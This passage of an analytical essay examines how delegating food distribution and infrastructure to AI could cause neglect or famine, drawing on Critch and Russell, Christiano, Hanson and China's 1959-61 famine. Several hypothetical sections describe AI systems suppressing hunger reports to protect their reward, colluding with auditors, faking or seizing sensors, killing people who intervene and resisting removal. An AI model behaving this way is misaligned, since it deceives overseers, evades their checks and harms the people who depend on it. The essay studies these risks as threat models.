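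A farm sprayer such as John Deere's See & Spray photographs the ground and sprays each plant it identifies as a weed. Nobody could approve each of those decisions, but the farmer still chooses the field, the chemical and the day, and a fault damages only part of one farm's crop.

Food companies probably delegate more decisions to software. A supermarket chain with 30,000 products in 500 shops has 15 million stock levels to watch, so software places routine orders and staff deal with the exceptions. In June 2025, a cyberattack led United Natural Foods, a large American grocery distributor, to shut down its ordering systems, and shelves at some Whole Foods shops soon emptied. The shortages show how much shops depend on software, whether or not it uses AI.

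### How authority grows

A country's food supply can come to depend on AI without any minister deciding that it should. Suppose a food haulage firm buys a system that proposes routes, and a dispatcher approves each one. With 400 routes in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. The system works well and the firm grows, and soon she is officially supervising 4,000 routes a shift, with about seven seconds for each. Her employer notices that she almost never changes a route and that trucks are waiting for her approval, so it lets the system send them without it.

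Rivals copy the firm because its deliveries are faster and cheaper. They also have a reason to get rid of their fallback. Suppose that keeping enough dispatchers to run the trucks by hand costs a firm 3 per tonne of freight each year, and that the system fails once in 50 years, costing the firm 100 per tonne. The firm's expected loss is 2 per tonne a year, so it saves money by dismissing the dispatchers. If the failure also costs the people who go hungry 1,000 per tonne, the expected loss to everyone is 22 a year, far more than the dispatchers cost. But the firm bears only 2 of that 22, and if it keeps the dispatchers, it has to charge more than rivals that dismiss theirs.

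Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) gives the fullest account of where such competition could lead. Its fictional story about the "production web", which Growiec and Prettner cite, begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The managers find that it can also direct their staff, and versions of it spread through nearly every industry. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous payments. Companies that keep human workers can't match their competitors' prices, so they close or automate.

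Automated companies also prefer to trade with one another, because people slow deals down. Eventually a group of companies in materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply everything it needs. The group still sells cheap goods to everyone else, but could carry on without human workers or customers. That removes the protection export workers had in the food example, where starving them would have reduced exports.

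Each company pursues a mix of profit, size, market share and status that its software learned by imitating business leaders. Auditors learn little because the companies leave few records a person can follow. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, people already depend on them for basic needs, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running out. In the best ending, people shut the companies down and face decades of hardship, possibly including famine.

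The owners of these companies need drinking water too, and a system that served them well wouldn't use it up. So either the systems have stopped doing what their owners want, or the owners want to slow down but can't agree to do so together. Critch and Russell rely on both explanations. Governments also restrict companies for much less than this, and a very productive economy could set aside enough land and water for people at little cost. The scenario therefore requires that governments act too late or depend on the companies too much to restrict them.

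In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a similar economy, in which AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code and operate much critical infrastructure. He points out that most people already don't understand how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does, but in the economy he imagines, there may be nobody who does.

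This makes the faulty rewards described earlier more likely to matter. When people can't judge a system's decisions, they have to train it by letting it act and measuring the results. They also have to rely on other AI systems to catch its mistakes. ERCOT's price checker is a small early example of software checking software. Christiano doesn't think any of this is necessarily bad, and he expects it in good futures as well. His talk is about systems that take control from people, but in the economy he describes, a bad reward in an important system would be enough to cause neglect.

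He also thought that, as of February 2023, people would "probably be OK" if every system trained by deep learning turned against them at once. Going by ERCOT's description, Texas would have lost some useful forecasts without such systems in 2025, but not the program that dispatches its power plants.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is more sceptical. It argues that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and that people can keep it as a tool under their control. The experience of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, supports the claim about slow adoption. Its data are scattered and often incomplete, few of its staff know machine learning, and engineers hesitate to trust a model whose outputs they can't explain. Even in *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of a heavily automated economy, slow adopters fail because they can't compete on price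 only in the mid and late 2030s.

Grid operators and water utilities usually have no rivals in their areas, so competition is also a poor explanation for why they would delegate work to AI. They may still do so to save money, replace retiring staff or cope with rising demand. But no competitor will put them out of business for keeping people in the control room, and regulators can let them pass the cost of those staff on to customers. Hauliers, food wholesalers and large farms have much less freedom to keep people in such jobs.

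### What happens to the fallback

Critch and Russell compare dependence on AI to ants' dependence on acacia trees. Some ant species that feed on the trees eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting them. People also lose skills, though more reversibly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases but takes away the routine practice that would prepare them.

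Experiments with airline pilots suggest that when people rely on automation, their mental skills fade before their manual ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. Similarly, if AI ran a country's food distribution, dispatchers might forget how to route trucks even though drivers could still drive them.

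A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a decline over a much shorter time among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The study compared examinations performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in only 22.4 percent. The study wasn't randomized, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

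A fallback can also be skilled but too small. Suppose the food country once had 4,000 dispatchers, each handling 25 trucks, and now has 400, all in perfect practice. They can run 10,000 of the country's 100,000 trucks. If each dispatcher can train four new people in six months while still working, the country will have 2,000 dispatchers after six months and enough for every truck after a year. With three months of grain in the silos, it would run short long before then.

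In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand. A newer grid without manual switches or the staff to operate them might have taken much longer to recover.

ERCOT's staff also seem to have the skills to run the grid without AI. ERCOT has traditionally hired people with power-system experience and trained them on the job, so it is short of staff who understand machine learning. Hiring more machine-learning specialists needn't weaken its ability to operate without AI unless they replace the people who know the grid.

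### One fault in many places

A country whose food system fails can buy grain from its neighbours if their systems still work. In a *common-mode failure*, many services fail together because they share a faulty part, such as an AI model. Sienicki and Sienicki note that shared models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions could link failures that would otherwise stay separate.

Suppose 20 countries each have a 1 percent chance of a food-system failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 happen in the same year is 1 in 10^40. If every failure comes from one fault that all the systems share, the chance is 1 in 100. If only a tenth of each country's risk comes from the shared fault, the chance is still about 1 in 1,000. Each country's own risk is 1 percent in all three cases, so a country that looked only at its own record would see no difference.

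AI systems from different companies could neglect the same tasks if they are all rewarded for the same thing. Twenty countries might buy from different companies and still all score their systems on the value of goods shipped, because every ministry already has that figure. Buying from several companies protects against a fault in one model, but not against every buyer choosing the same poor measure.

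Having copies of a model check one another may not help either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when AI agents share a weakness, they can all confidently reach the same wrong conclusion. The person in charge then sees a plan that seems to have passed several checks.

In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one service causes others to fail. On 28 April 2025, a chain of voltage problems blacked out nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The blackout stopped trains and interrupted card payments and phone networks. Engineers had restored most of the power by the next morning. No AI system is known to have caused the blackout.

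The Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025 combined the two kinds of failure. Woods (2025), who studies how complex systems fail, cites it as a case where one breakdown at one organization deprived many seemingly unrelated organizations of critical services. According to Amazon, a timing fault in its automation left a database service's address record blank. Other Amazon services that depended on the database also failed, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

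Delegated systems could also create a cascade without breaking down. Suppose the food country's grid system is rewarded for electricity sales, and in a shortage it cuts off the line that brings in the least money. That line powers the irrigation pumps in a poor valley. The harvest there shrinks, so the food system sends fewer trucks, even though residents now need more food from outside. Each system raises its own score and makes the other's neglect worse.

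Automated decisions can also combine to cause harm very quickly. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed that damage, but a missed sowing can't be made up until the next season.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Asaf Tzachor and colleagues warned of several of these dangers in farming. Farm data may be unreliable or unsuited to the places where people use it. A model optimized only for high yields could damage soil and water, as in the food country example, where the reward omits soil. Using the same platforms on a large scale would also expose many farms at once to accidents and cyberattacks. The researchers recommended involving ecologists in the design and trying systems out under supervision before using them widely.

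In 2022, when a model recommended more fertilizer, the farmer usually still had to buy it. AI agents can now carry out much more of this work themselves. The agents that run Andon Labs' shop and café already choose suppliers and place orders, and the same technology could order fertilizer or book a grain truck. Regulators have begun to react. In *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (Afreen, 2026), Dennis DiBari of New York's Department of Public Service describes AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that hardly existed a few years ago.

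### Hundreds of millions of farms

Food production is spread across so many farms that it is hard to imagine one AI system running it. Sarah Lowder and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the world has more than 608 million farms. About 84 percent are smaller than two hectares, and together these small farms grow roughly a third of the world's food. Many of the families who work them own no tractor. They grow different crops in different climates under different governments, and most eat some of what they grow. Even in the United States, only 27 percent of farms used any precision agriculture in 2023, according to the Department of Agriculture. A faulty system might ruin the harvest on the farms that use it, but it couldn't stop farmers who work by hand from planting.

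This is a very good objection to scenarios in which one system controls the world's fields, but it is weaker against a failure in the infrastructure and suppliers that farms share. Large farms are few but cover most of the world's farmland, and the billions of people who live in cities grow almost none of their own food. Most of what they eat has to pass through ports, warehouses and trucks. A country with a million independent farms might have one railway, a few fertilizer importers and two or three payment networks. An AI system that controlled any of these could cause a food shortage without managing any farms.

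How quickly and widely people would go hungry depends on which shared service fails.

- *Transport*: cities could run short within days or weeks, while farmers have grain they can't sell.
- *Fuel*: tractors and trucks stop, though farms that use animals or hand tools can still plant.
- *Payments*: people with money in the bank can't spend it, but shops and governments could extend credit or hand out food.
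- *Fertilizer*: this year's food is unaffected, but the next harvest shrinks on every farm that relied on it.
- *Seed*: farms that buy new seed each year may have none to plant.

Small farms have some protection from faults at large seed companies. Shawn McGuire and Louise Sperling studied where small farmers in five African countries and Haiti got their seed, and reported in 2016 that about 90 percent came from informal sources, such as their own harvest, neighbours and local markets. Such a fault would have little effect on most of these farmers.

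The shared services, such as ports, fuel companies and banks, also belong to different owners and mostly use different software. A worldwide food failure would require AI systems to control several of these services in many countries and to suffer the same fault at about the same time. Today's deployments are far from meeting those conditions. They are much closer to what it would take to cause a serious failure in one country that relies on a single distributor or freight scheduler and has let its fallback shrink.

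### Rules that limit delegation

In North America, some of the strongest limits on delegation come from security standards that weren't written to limit it. Electricity companies must follow these standards for the computers that run the grid. ERCOT says the standards' definitions may need to change before grid operators can properly use cloud computing for these computers' work. Machine learning often relies on the cloud, so this slows its adoption. If regulators revise the standards to make cloud computing secure, they will also remove that obstacle to delegation.

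New York's order requires utilities to disclose their AI systems and their policies for using them, but doesn't specify which decisions they should leave to people. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies in several other countries published nonbinding guidance on the same subject. They advise operators to keep people in a position to intervene and to plan for the AI failing.

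The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system has to keep records, and its design must let people oversee it, override it and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a system that acts without such approval can still be legal. It also doesn't require an operator to keep enough staff to run the service after stopping the system.

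These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Systems in use before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay gives companies more time to install systems that may remain exempt for years.

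The Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include growing or distributing food. An AI system that decided which villages got flour could therefore fall outside these duties even after 2027, while one that protected water pressure in the same villages would have to let a person override it.

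## Whether people would notice the neglect and could correct it

The right to override a food system is of little use unless somebody knows there is a reason to use it. Many people would expect someone to notice, because hunger is hard to miss. Hungry families complain, sell their animals and move to the cities. Bread prices rise, and journalists write about it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because a government that has to win elections can't ignore one. On this view, the ministry in the food example would hear about the hill villages within weeks, send flour, and then repair the system or buy a better one.

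This may be the best objection to the whole scenario, because it depends only on people reacting to hunger as they usually have, and not on any claim about how AI systems work.

### An ordinary problem with agents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson gives the objection a theoretical basis by treating such worries as a case of the *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as a homeowner or a ministry, pays an agent to do something but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can use this to gain a little extra, called an *agency rent*, and the principal gets less than a perfect agent would have delivered.

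Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work done. Suppose human contractors running a country's food supply produced 100 units of value and wasted 10, leaving the country with 90. If an AI system produces 200 and wastes the same share, the country gets 180. People would be worse off with the AI system only if it wasted more than 110 of its 200 units, or 55 percent instead of 10. Hanson knows of nothing in the large economic literature on agents that predicts such a jump.

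The principal-agent literature also does not find that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet they still predict modest losses. Agents are harder to manage when they can hide their actions or coordinate with each other, when results are noisy, when people are impatient, and when no similar agent is available as a replacement. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would do worse if the candidates were more capable. He thinks the burden of argument falls on anyone who believes that AI agents are radically different.

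Critics soon pointed out that some child monarchs did very badly. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his official protector took the throne as Richard III. But advisers have deposed many adult monarchs too, so such cases count against Hanson's argument only if children lost their thrones this way more often than adults did.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) report that an extensive search of that literature found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also note that most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it is easy to write a model without this assumption. If a principal rewards an agent for removing carbon dioxide, and hasn't thought of a chemical reaction that would do this and also kill everyone, the contract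 may reward the agent for killing everyone. Garrett suggested that economists give such models little attention because the conclusion follows so directly.

The food ministry made this kind of mistake on a smaller scale. It expected the system to raise the value of the food shipped by letting less fruit rot, and didn't consider that the system could also do so by replacing millet with almonds.

In the discussion of Carlier and Davidson's article, Hanson replied that people can complain about the limits of any theory's models. He argued that real employers are also unaware of many things their agents might do, and that economists would have had good reason to study this unawareness if it explained a large share of real failures.

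Hanson seems right that ability alone doesn't make an agent worse. In the vending simulations, the model that earned the most was also the one that never lied. But several items on his list fit a food system. Results are noisy because harvests depend on the weather, and skipped upkeep causes damage years later. If every supplier builds on the same AI model, the ministry can't easily find a different agent. An agency rent is also a loss to the principal, which here is the ministry. The hill families are not party to the contract, so their hunger needn't harm the ministry unless they can vote it out or embarrass it.

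### When the reports are part of the score

The time people have to correct the neglect matters as much as whether they notice it. The *warning* is the time from the first sign somebody could act on to the last moment when acting would still prevent mass death.

In the original example, the shipping figures are accurate but contain no information about hunger. Warning signs could appear for a year or two, from when the first village goes hungry until a harvest fails and the silos are empty. Officials who look only at the score would miss these signs.

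The ministry might therefore lower the system's score for each reported case of hunger. Suppose that feeding a thousand hungry people in the hills lowers the system's reward by 50 units. The reports come from a nurse who travels on one of the system's trucks to weigh the children there. If the system cancels her trip, the reports stop and the system saves fuel. The next sign of hunger may be families arriving in town on foot, which would leave the ministry perhaps a few weeks to save the people still in the hills.

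The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes this problem for a whole society. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep those that work, but it is much less useful for goals that people can't measure. In Christiano's examples, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. As AI improves, he expects the measurable goals to displace the others. In his scenario, police systems suppress complaints and hide their failures, and advisers persuade investors that their money has done good.

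In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice such problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. Eventually this repair work becomes too complicated for people, and they hand it to AI systems, which judge the repairs by some other measurable result. Christiano doubts that there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether life is improving. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

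This account ends with people having lost their influence over where society is going, but nobody starves. When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano about it, he said people would probably be wealthier in absolute terms unless they came into conflict with the AI systems. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer while reducing their share of influence.

Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, gave a historical reason to doubt even that much decline. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have used more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. People also change proxies that work badly. YouTube's recommendation system once maximized clicks, but the company later modified it to learn from viewers' feedback. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), thinks instead that Christiano's picture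 is too mild, because a system that pursued low crime hard enough would have no reason to stop at better schools and less lead pollution, and might move on to rewiring people's brains.

Garfinkel's point is especially strong for food, because counting deaths or measuring a child's arm is far easier than measuring whether somebody lives well. The ministry could learn about the hunger for very little money by sending its own surveyors to the hills in vehicles the system doesn't control. But it would have to want to know, and to survey hunger rather than wait for death records, which would show the problem only after people had died.

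### A society that checks carefully

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines people who do take such precautions. He says society handles AI better in the story than he expects in reality, but the technical problem is harder and the outcome is worse.

The early failures are embarrassing but limited. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city after making sure that messages from the city still sound cheerful. People respond sensibly by penalizing fraud whenever it comes to light, correcting old scores when an audit changes, and installing many cameras so that disabling one achieves nothing. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious, whether now or next year.

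For a long time these measures would protect the food country very well. A famine would show up on camera, so the systems would predict the penalty and keep delivering flour. But the economy would become too complicated for people to follow, and other AI systems would build and maintain the sensors. Some auditors, trained to be sceptical, would always report a danger they couldn't demonstrate, and the rest would always report that all was well, so people would stop listening. They would get almost no usable warning before the machines eventually disabled the sensors, replaced the incoming data with good news, and stopped or killed anyone who tried to intervene.

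One reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that people would have to be unable to see the plan's danger even after someone pointed it out, and that this made the story more pessimistic than he expected reality to be. That assumption is especially demanding for food, because if an inspector reports that a silo is empty, a person can check by looking inside.

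Inspection by AI can fail without such an elaborate plan. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers teams in which a supervising agent assigns subtasks to other agents and combines their answers. The other agents have information that the supervisor lacks. This does no harm while they report truthfully, but if their incentives differ from the supervisor's, the supervisor has the same problem with them that the ministry has with its food system.

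These accounts require very different amounts of deception.

| What happens | Does the AI deceive anyone? | What people could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The score leaves out the hill villages | No, the figures are accurate | Hungry villages, for a year or two |
| The system learns that some plans produce fewer reports of hunger | It misleads people, perhaps without any aim of doing so | Missing reports, then people leaving |
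| Proxies gradually steer a whole society | Yes, increasingly, because manipulation improves the figures | A vague sense that something is wrong, for years |
| Systems keep every sensor reading good and finally seize the sensors | Yes | Very little |
| A system with some other goal behaves well until people can't remove it | Yes, from training onward | Good behaviour |

Neglect in the strict sense requires only what the first two rows describe. These are the easiest to believe, because they require so little of the AI, and also the easiest to correct, because an official can still drive to the hills to check. The last row comes from variants that Christiano discusses at the end of his story, in which the system only has to keep people from taking back what it controls and doesn't have to fool the sensors.

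### Damage that builds slowly

Hunger is visible, but its causes may not be. Soil, seed and machinery can all deteriorate while people eat normally.

Suppose that poor upkeep of the soil reduces the country's harvest each year by 2 percent of its original size, and that weather typically moves any single harvest up or down by 10 percent. After five years, the lost fertility costs about as much as one ordinary bad season. With *n* years of harvest figures, a statistician can estimate the yearly trend with a standard error of about

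10 / √(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12) percentage points.

The statistician can be reasonably confident that the decline is real only once this error is no more than half the trend, or 1 point. That takes 11 years of figures, and by then harvests are a fifth smaller. Someone who tested the soil could find the problem much sooner. There could therefore be a decade of warning, but people who only weigh the grain would miss most of it.

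Exhausted soil usually still produces some crops. At Rothamsted in England, a strip of wheat that has had no fertilizer or manure since 1843 still yields about a tonne per hectare. That is far too little to feed a modern population, but yields take many seasons to fall that low, which gives people time to respond.

People would have less time to correct the neglect of seed. Suppose each tonne of seed produces 20 tonnes of grain, and the system sells nine-tenths of the seed for export. People have until the next sowing, perhaps a few months, to replace it, and only someone who opens the seed store will notice the loss. If nobody replaces the seed, the next harvest will be a tenth of its usual size. Half of that harvest would be enough to plant every field again, so the country could return to full production one season later, but people with almost nothing to eat would have to leave that half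 uneaten.

Spare equipment can also hide neglect. If irrigation requires 80 pumps, the country has 100, and 10 wear out each year, the system can stop replacing them for two years before any field dries out. In the third year, the number of working pumps falls to 70. An official who had counted the spares would have had two years to order more.

Years of warning don't guarantee that anyone will act. In August 2022 the main water treatment plant in Jackson, Mississippi, failed after years of poor maintenance, and about 150,000 people lost reliable running water. Residents had complained for years, and federal regulators had issued an emergency order about the water system in 2020. The neglect continued even though no AI was hiding it, because repairs were expensive and putting them off for another year had usually worked.

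### Keeping a bad system running

Suppose the ministry notices the neglect and has the legal right to switch the system off. The system still delivers 80 percent of the food people need, because it neglects only the fifth of the population who live in the hills. The few remaining dispatchers can run only a tenth of the country's trucks without it. Switching it off would cut the food supply from 80 percent to about 10 percent, so even a minister who cared about the hill villages would be right to leave it on.

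Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as losing effective control while keeping formal authority. They add that stopping one component may not stop the process around it. For example, exporters may already have signed contracts for next year's almonds, and growers may have torn out the millet.

But the ministry can usually correct the neglect without shutting down the whole system. It could take a tenth of the trucks off the almond run and have its dispatchers send them to the hills. That would provide half the food people there need while the dispatchers trained others, and the cities would lose nothing. Better still, it could order the system to deliver a minimum amount to every district, which might take an afternoon. The harm from a shutdown would prevent the ministry from correcting the neglect only if such partial remedies also failed, perhaps because nobody understood the system well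 enough to change it, the supplier had gone out of business, or the system resisted changes that would lower its reward.

A correction also has to come in time. If the system leaves fields unsown in spring, people have to notice within the few weeks of the sowing season, when everyone still has enough to eat.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that people don't always need to understand a problem before they intervene, because a warning sign can trigger automatic limits. The food country could have a rule that if any district gets less than half its usual flour for two weeks, the state opens the grain reserve and a person takes over that district's trucks. The rule could take effect before any official discovered why the flour had stopped, but it would need delivery figures from somebody other than the system.

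Christiano gives another reason why people might not stop. In his stories, a country that shuts down its automated economy while others keep theirs risks becoming militarily irrelevant. This may explain why governments would keep automated arms factories they don't understand, but it is much less convincing for flour, because sending food to the hills would reduce export income somewhat and barely affect military strength.

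### Failures in many countries at once

A country whose neighbours use other food systems can compare its harvests with theirs. If its harvests shrink while theirs hold steady, the weather is unlikely to be the cause. When every country in a region uses the same system, their harvests can all shrink together, so no country can make this comparison or count on its neighbours for spare grain.

The spread of adoption dates may matter more than the number of countries that adopt an AI system. Suppose 20 countries adopt the same system to run their food production, and in each one the neglected soil fails eight years later. If they adopt it over ten years, the first country's soil fails in year 8 and the last country's would fail in year 18. A country that adopted it in year 5 has five years after the first failure to test its own soil. If all 20 adopt it within a year, the others have at most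 a season or two to act after the first failure.

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a much faster collapse. Training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour earns them more of it. People suppress the small failures they see, and Christiano points out that doing this well may prevent the medium-sized failures that would frighten them into a larger response. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts some of the automated systems. Their failures create conditions that other systems did not encounter in training, so those fail too, and frightened people make things worse. People might have only days or hours of warning, depending on how fast the systems act.

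In his account, the influence-seeking systems survive the collapse and people can't get rid of them, which makes it a takeover. But the same chain of failures could happen among systems that don't seek influence, as long as they are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions and people depend on all of them. People would then have to recover from the disaster, but the systems wouldn't be trying to stop them.

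### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

China's Great Famine, the worst in recorded history, shows that a government can miss or ignore mass hunger. Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died, depending on the estimate, nearly all in the countryside. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that a rigid formula for collecting grain was an important cause.

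By the late 1950s China's central government controlled the production and distribution of all food. About four-fifths of the population worked in farming. The state had banned private grain stores and food markets, people ate in communal kitchens, and peasants couldn't leave their villages. In 1958 the government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid industrialization that took labour and land away from grain and put resources into steel. Local officials, under pressure to meet targets, often overstated their harvests. At other times they had understated them to keep more grain, so the central government had reason to distrust any figure they sent.

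The government fixed each region's grain quota at the start of the year instead of relying on current reports. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so the quotas usually reflected production from two or more years before. In 1959 production per person fell by about 15 percent, while the share of grain the state took rose.

Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole still had enough food to prevent mass deaths. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, about 2,330 calories a day remained for each rural person, nearly three times the 800 or so needed. But the food was in the wrong places, and, unusually, death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person.

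They explain this with an invented country with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of food. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. The government allows for an occasional bad year and aims to give everyone the same amount on average, so it sets fixed quotas of 106 tons for A and 29 for B.

| | A keeps | B keeps | The city gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
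| Bad year (harvests down 20 percent) | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has about 335 tons of food and needs 300, yet region A, which has the best land, goes hungry. Moving six tons from the city to A would prevent this, but the quota doesn't change after the harvest.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, so political causes could explain many of the others. Inflated reports would have made the quotas worse, but the researchers argue that these reports alone can't explain why the most productive regions suffered most. Because officials had falsified many records, the researchers estimated harvests from weather and land quality. They also checked the pattern against the number of people born in each county who were still alive in 1990.

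In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine at a meeting in Lushan, about four months before officials collected that year's grain. Other leaders didn't believe him, or blamed peasants and local officials for not following the collective system. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government didn't respond systematically until the summer, a year after Peng spoke.

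The government then sent workers back from the cities to the farms, let households cook and store their own food again, allowed peasants to grow strips of sweet potatoes, and sometimes ignored illegal food trading. Even so, the 1960 harvest fell again, because the farmers were weak and people had eaten the seed. The famine ended in 1961 after the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves, and began to import more grain than it exported. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30 percent to about 10 percent by 1965.

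This case closely resembles the food country in some respects. A quota that had once worked well continued to determine where the grain went after conditions changed, and the people who knew about the hunger couldn't change it. The quota could cause too much grain to be taken without anyone being deceived.

But an AI system could help remove the delay that Meng and colleagues blame. About seven people in Beijing made nearly all the decisions about quotas, using figures that were years old, and poor roads slowed them further. A system with satellite images and nightly reports from every depot could lower region A's quota within days of a bad harvest. It would do so only if its reward gave it a reason to, but a ministry that wanted to feed region A would have far better tools than China had in 1959.

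The Chinese state also used force to keep people from getting food on their own. An AI food system that neglects the hill villages has no police of its own, so unless the government stops them, families can leave, trade with neighbours or plant their own millet. If the government allows this, the neglect should kill fewer people than a shortfall of the same size did in China.

On the other hand, most Chinese people were farmers who knew how to grow food without machines, so they could resume farming once the government let them. A country that had handed its farms to an AI system a generation earlier would first have to find people who remembered how to farm.

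## How many people would survive a failure of food and infrastructure

People who have to relearn farming need food in the meantime, and for most of the world that would be stored grain. On 4 December 2026, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast that the world would use 2,974 million tonnes of cereals in the 2026/27 season. It also forecast that a record 979.9 million tonnes would be left in store when the season ends in 2027, according to *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

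### How long the grain would last

Suppose every harvest stopped at that point, while people and animals kept eating as usual and factories kept turning maize into ethanol. The grain would last

979.9 / 2,974 × 365 ≈ 120 days.

People could make the grain stocks last longer by no longer feeding grain to animals. In 2025/26, livestock ate about 927 million tonnes of coarse grains such as maize and barley, according to FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025). FAO's figure for wheat is another 164 million tonnes. Without this 1,090 million tonnes, yearly use would fall to 1,884 million tonnes, and the stocks would last 190 days.

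Much of what remains becomes fuel, beer or seed, or is wasted. People directly eat about 40 percent of the world's cereals, according to OECD's *Cereals*, or about 1,190 million tonnes a year. At that rate, all the stored grain would last about 300 days if none went to other uses. But this assumes people still have all their other food, and cereals supply less than half of what they eat. Someone living on grain alone needs about 0.6 kilograms a day for 2,100 calories, which comes to 5 million tonnes a day for 8.3 billion people.

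| How people use the stored grain | Tonnes used per year (millions) | Days it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 2,974 | 120 |
| As now, but none for animals | 1,884 | 190 |
| Only as people's usual cereals, with all other foods still available | 1,190 | 300 |
| As everyone's only food | 1,818 | 197 |

These times are somewhat pessimistic. FAO's stock figure is for the end of each country's season, just before the new harvest, when stores are lowest. Farmers who stopped feeding their animals could also slaughter them, which would add a lot of meat for a short time.

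For many people, though, the grain would run out much sooner, because stocks are unevenly distributed. AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026), a bulletin from ten international organizations, gives separate forecasts for the world with and without China. Its forecasts for wheat, maize and rice stocks add up to 881 million tonnes worldwide. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, holds 419 million tonnes of that, or 48 percent. At normal rates of use, stocks would last 259 days in China and 81 days in the rest of the world.

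Countries that rely on imports can also run short of grain if trade stops, even if their own harvests hold steady. A country that eats 100 units of grain a year, grows 40, and has 20 in store would fall short by 5 units a month without imports. Its stores would run out after four months, leaving it with 40 percent of its usual grain.

Hunger is already common even when the world has plenty of food. In November 2026, when FAO was forecasting record stocks, its *Elevated fertilizer and fuel costs are weighing on wheat planting decisions* listed 41 countries and territories that needed food from outside, mainly because of conflict, insecurity and bad weather. That same month, FAO attributed much of the rise in world stocks to wheat that exporters in Russia and Ukraine couldn't ship. That wheat counts towards the 120 days, but it can't feed anyone in Egypt until it arrives by ship.

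### Harvests without electricity or industry

Food stocks matter less if farmers can still harvest a crop. In the most relevant research, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) studied what would happen to yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat if the whole world lost its electricity, and with it the factories that make fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. The possible causes they considered were a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a pandemic and a cyberattack.

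Crop yields differ from place to place partly because of climate and soil, and partly because farmers use different amounts of fertilizer, pesticide, irrigation and machinery. The researchers used a statistical method called a generalized linear model to estimate how much of the difference is associated with each factor. They then reduced the industrial inputs to what would be left after the disaster, kept climate and soil the same, and calculated new yields.

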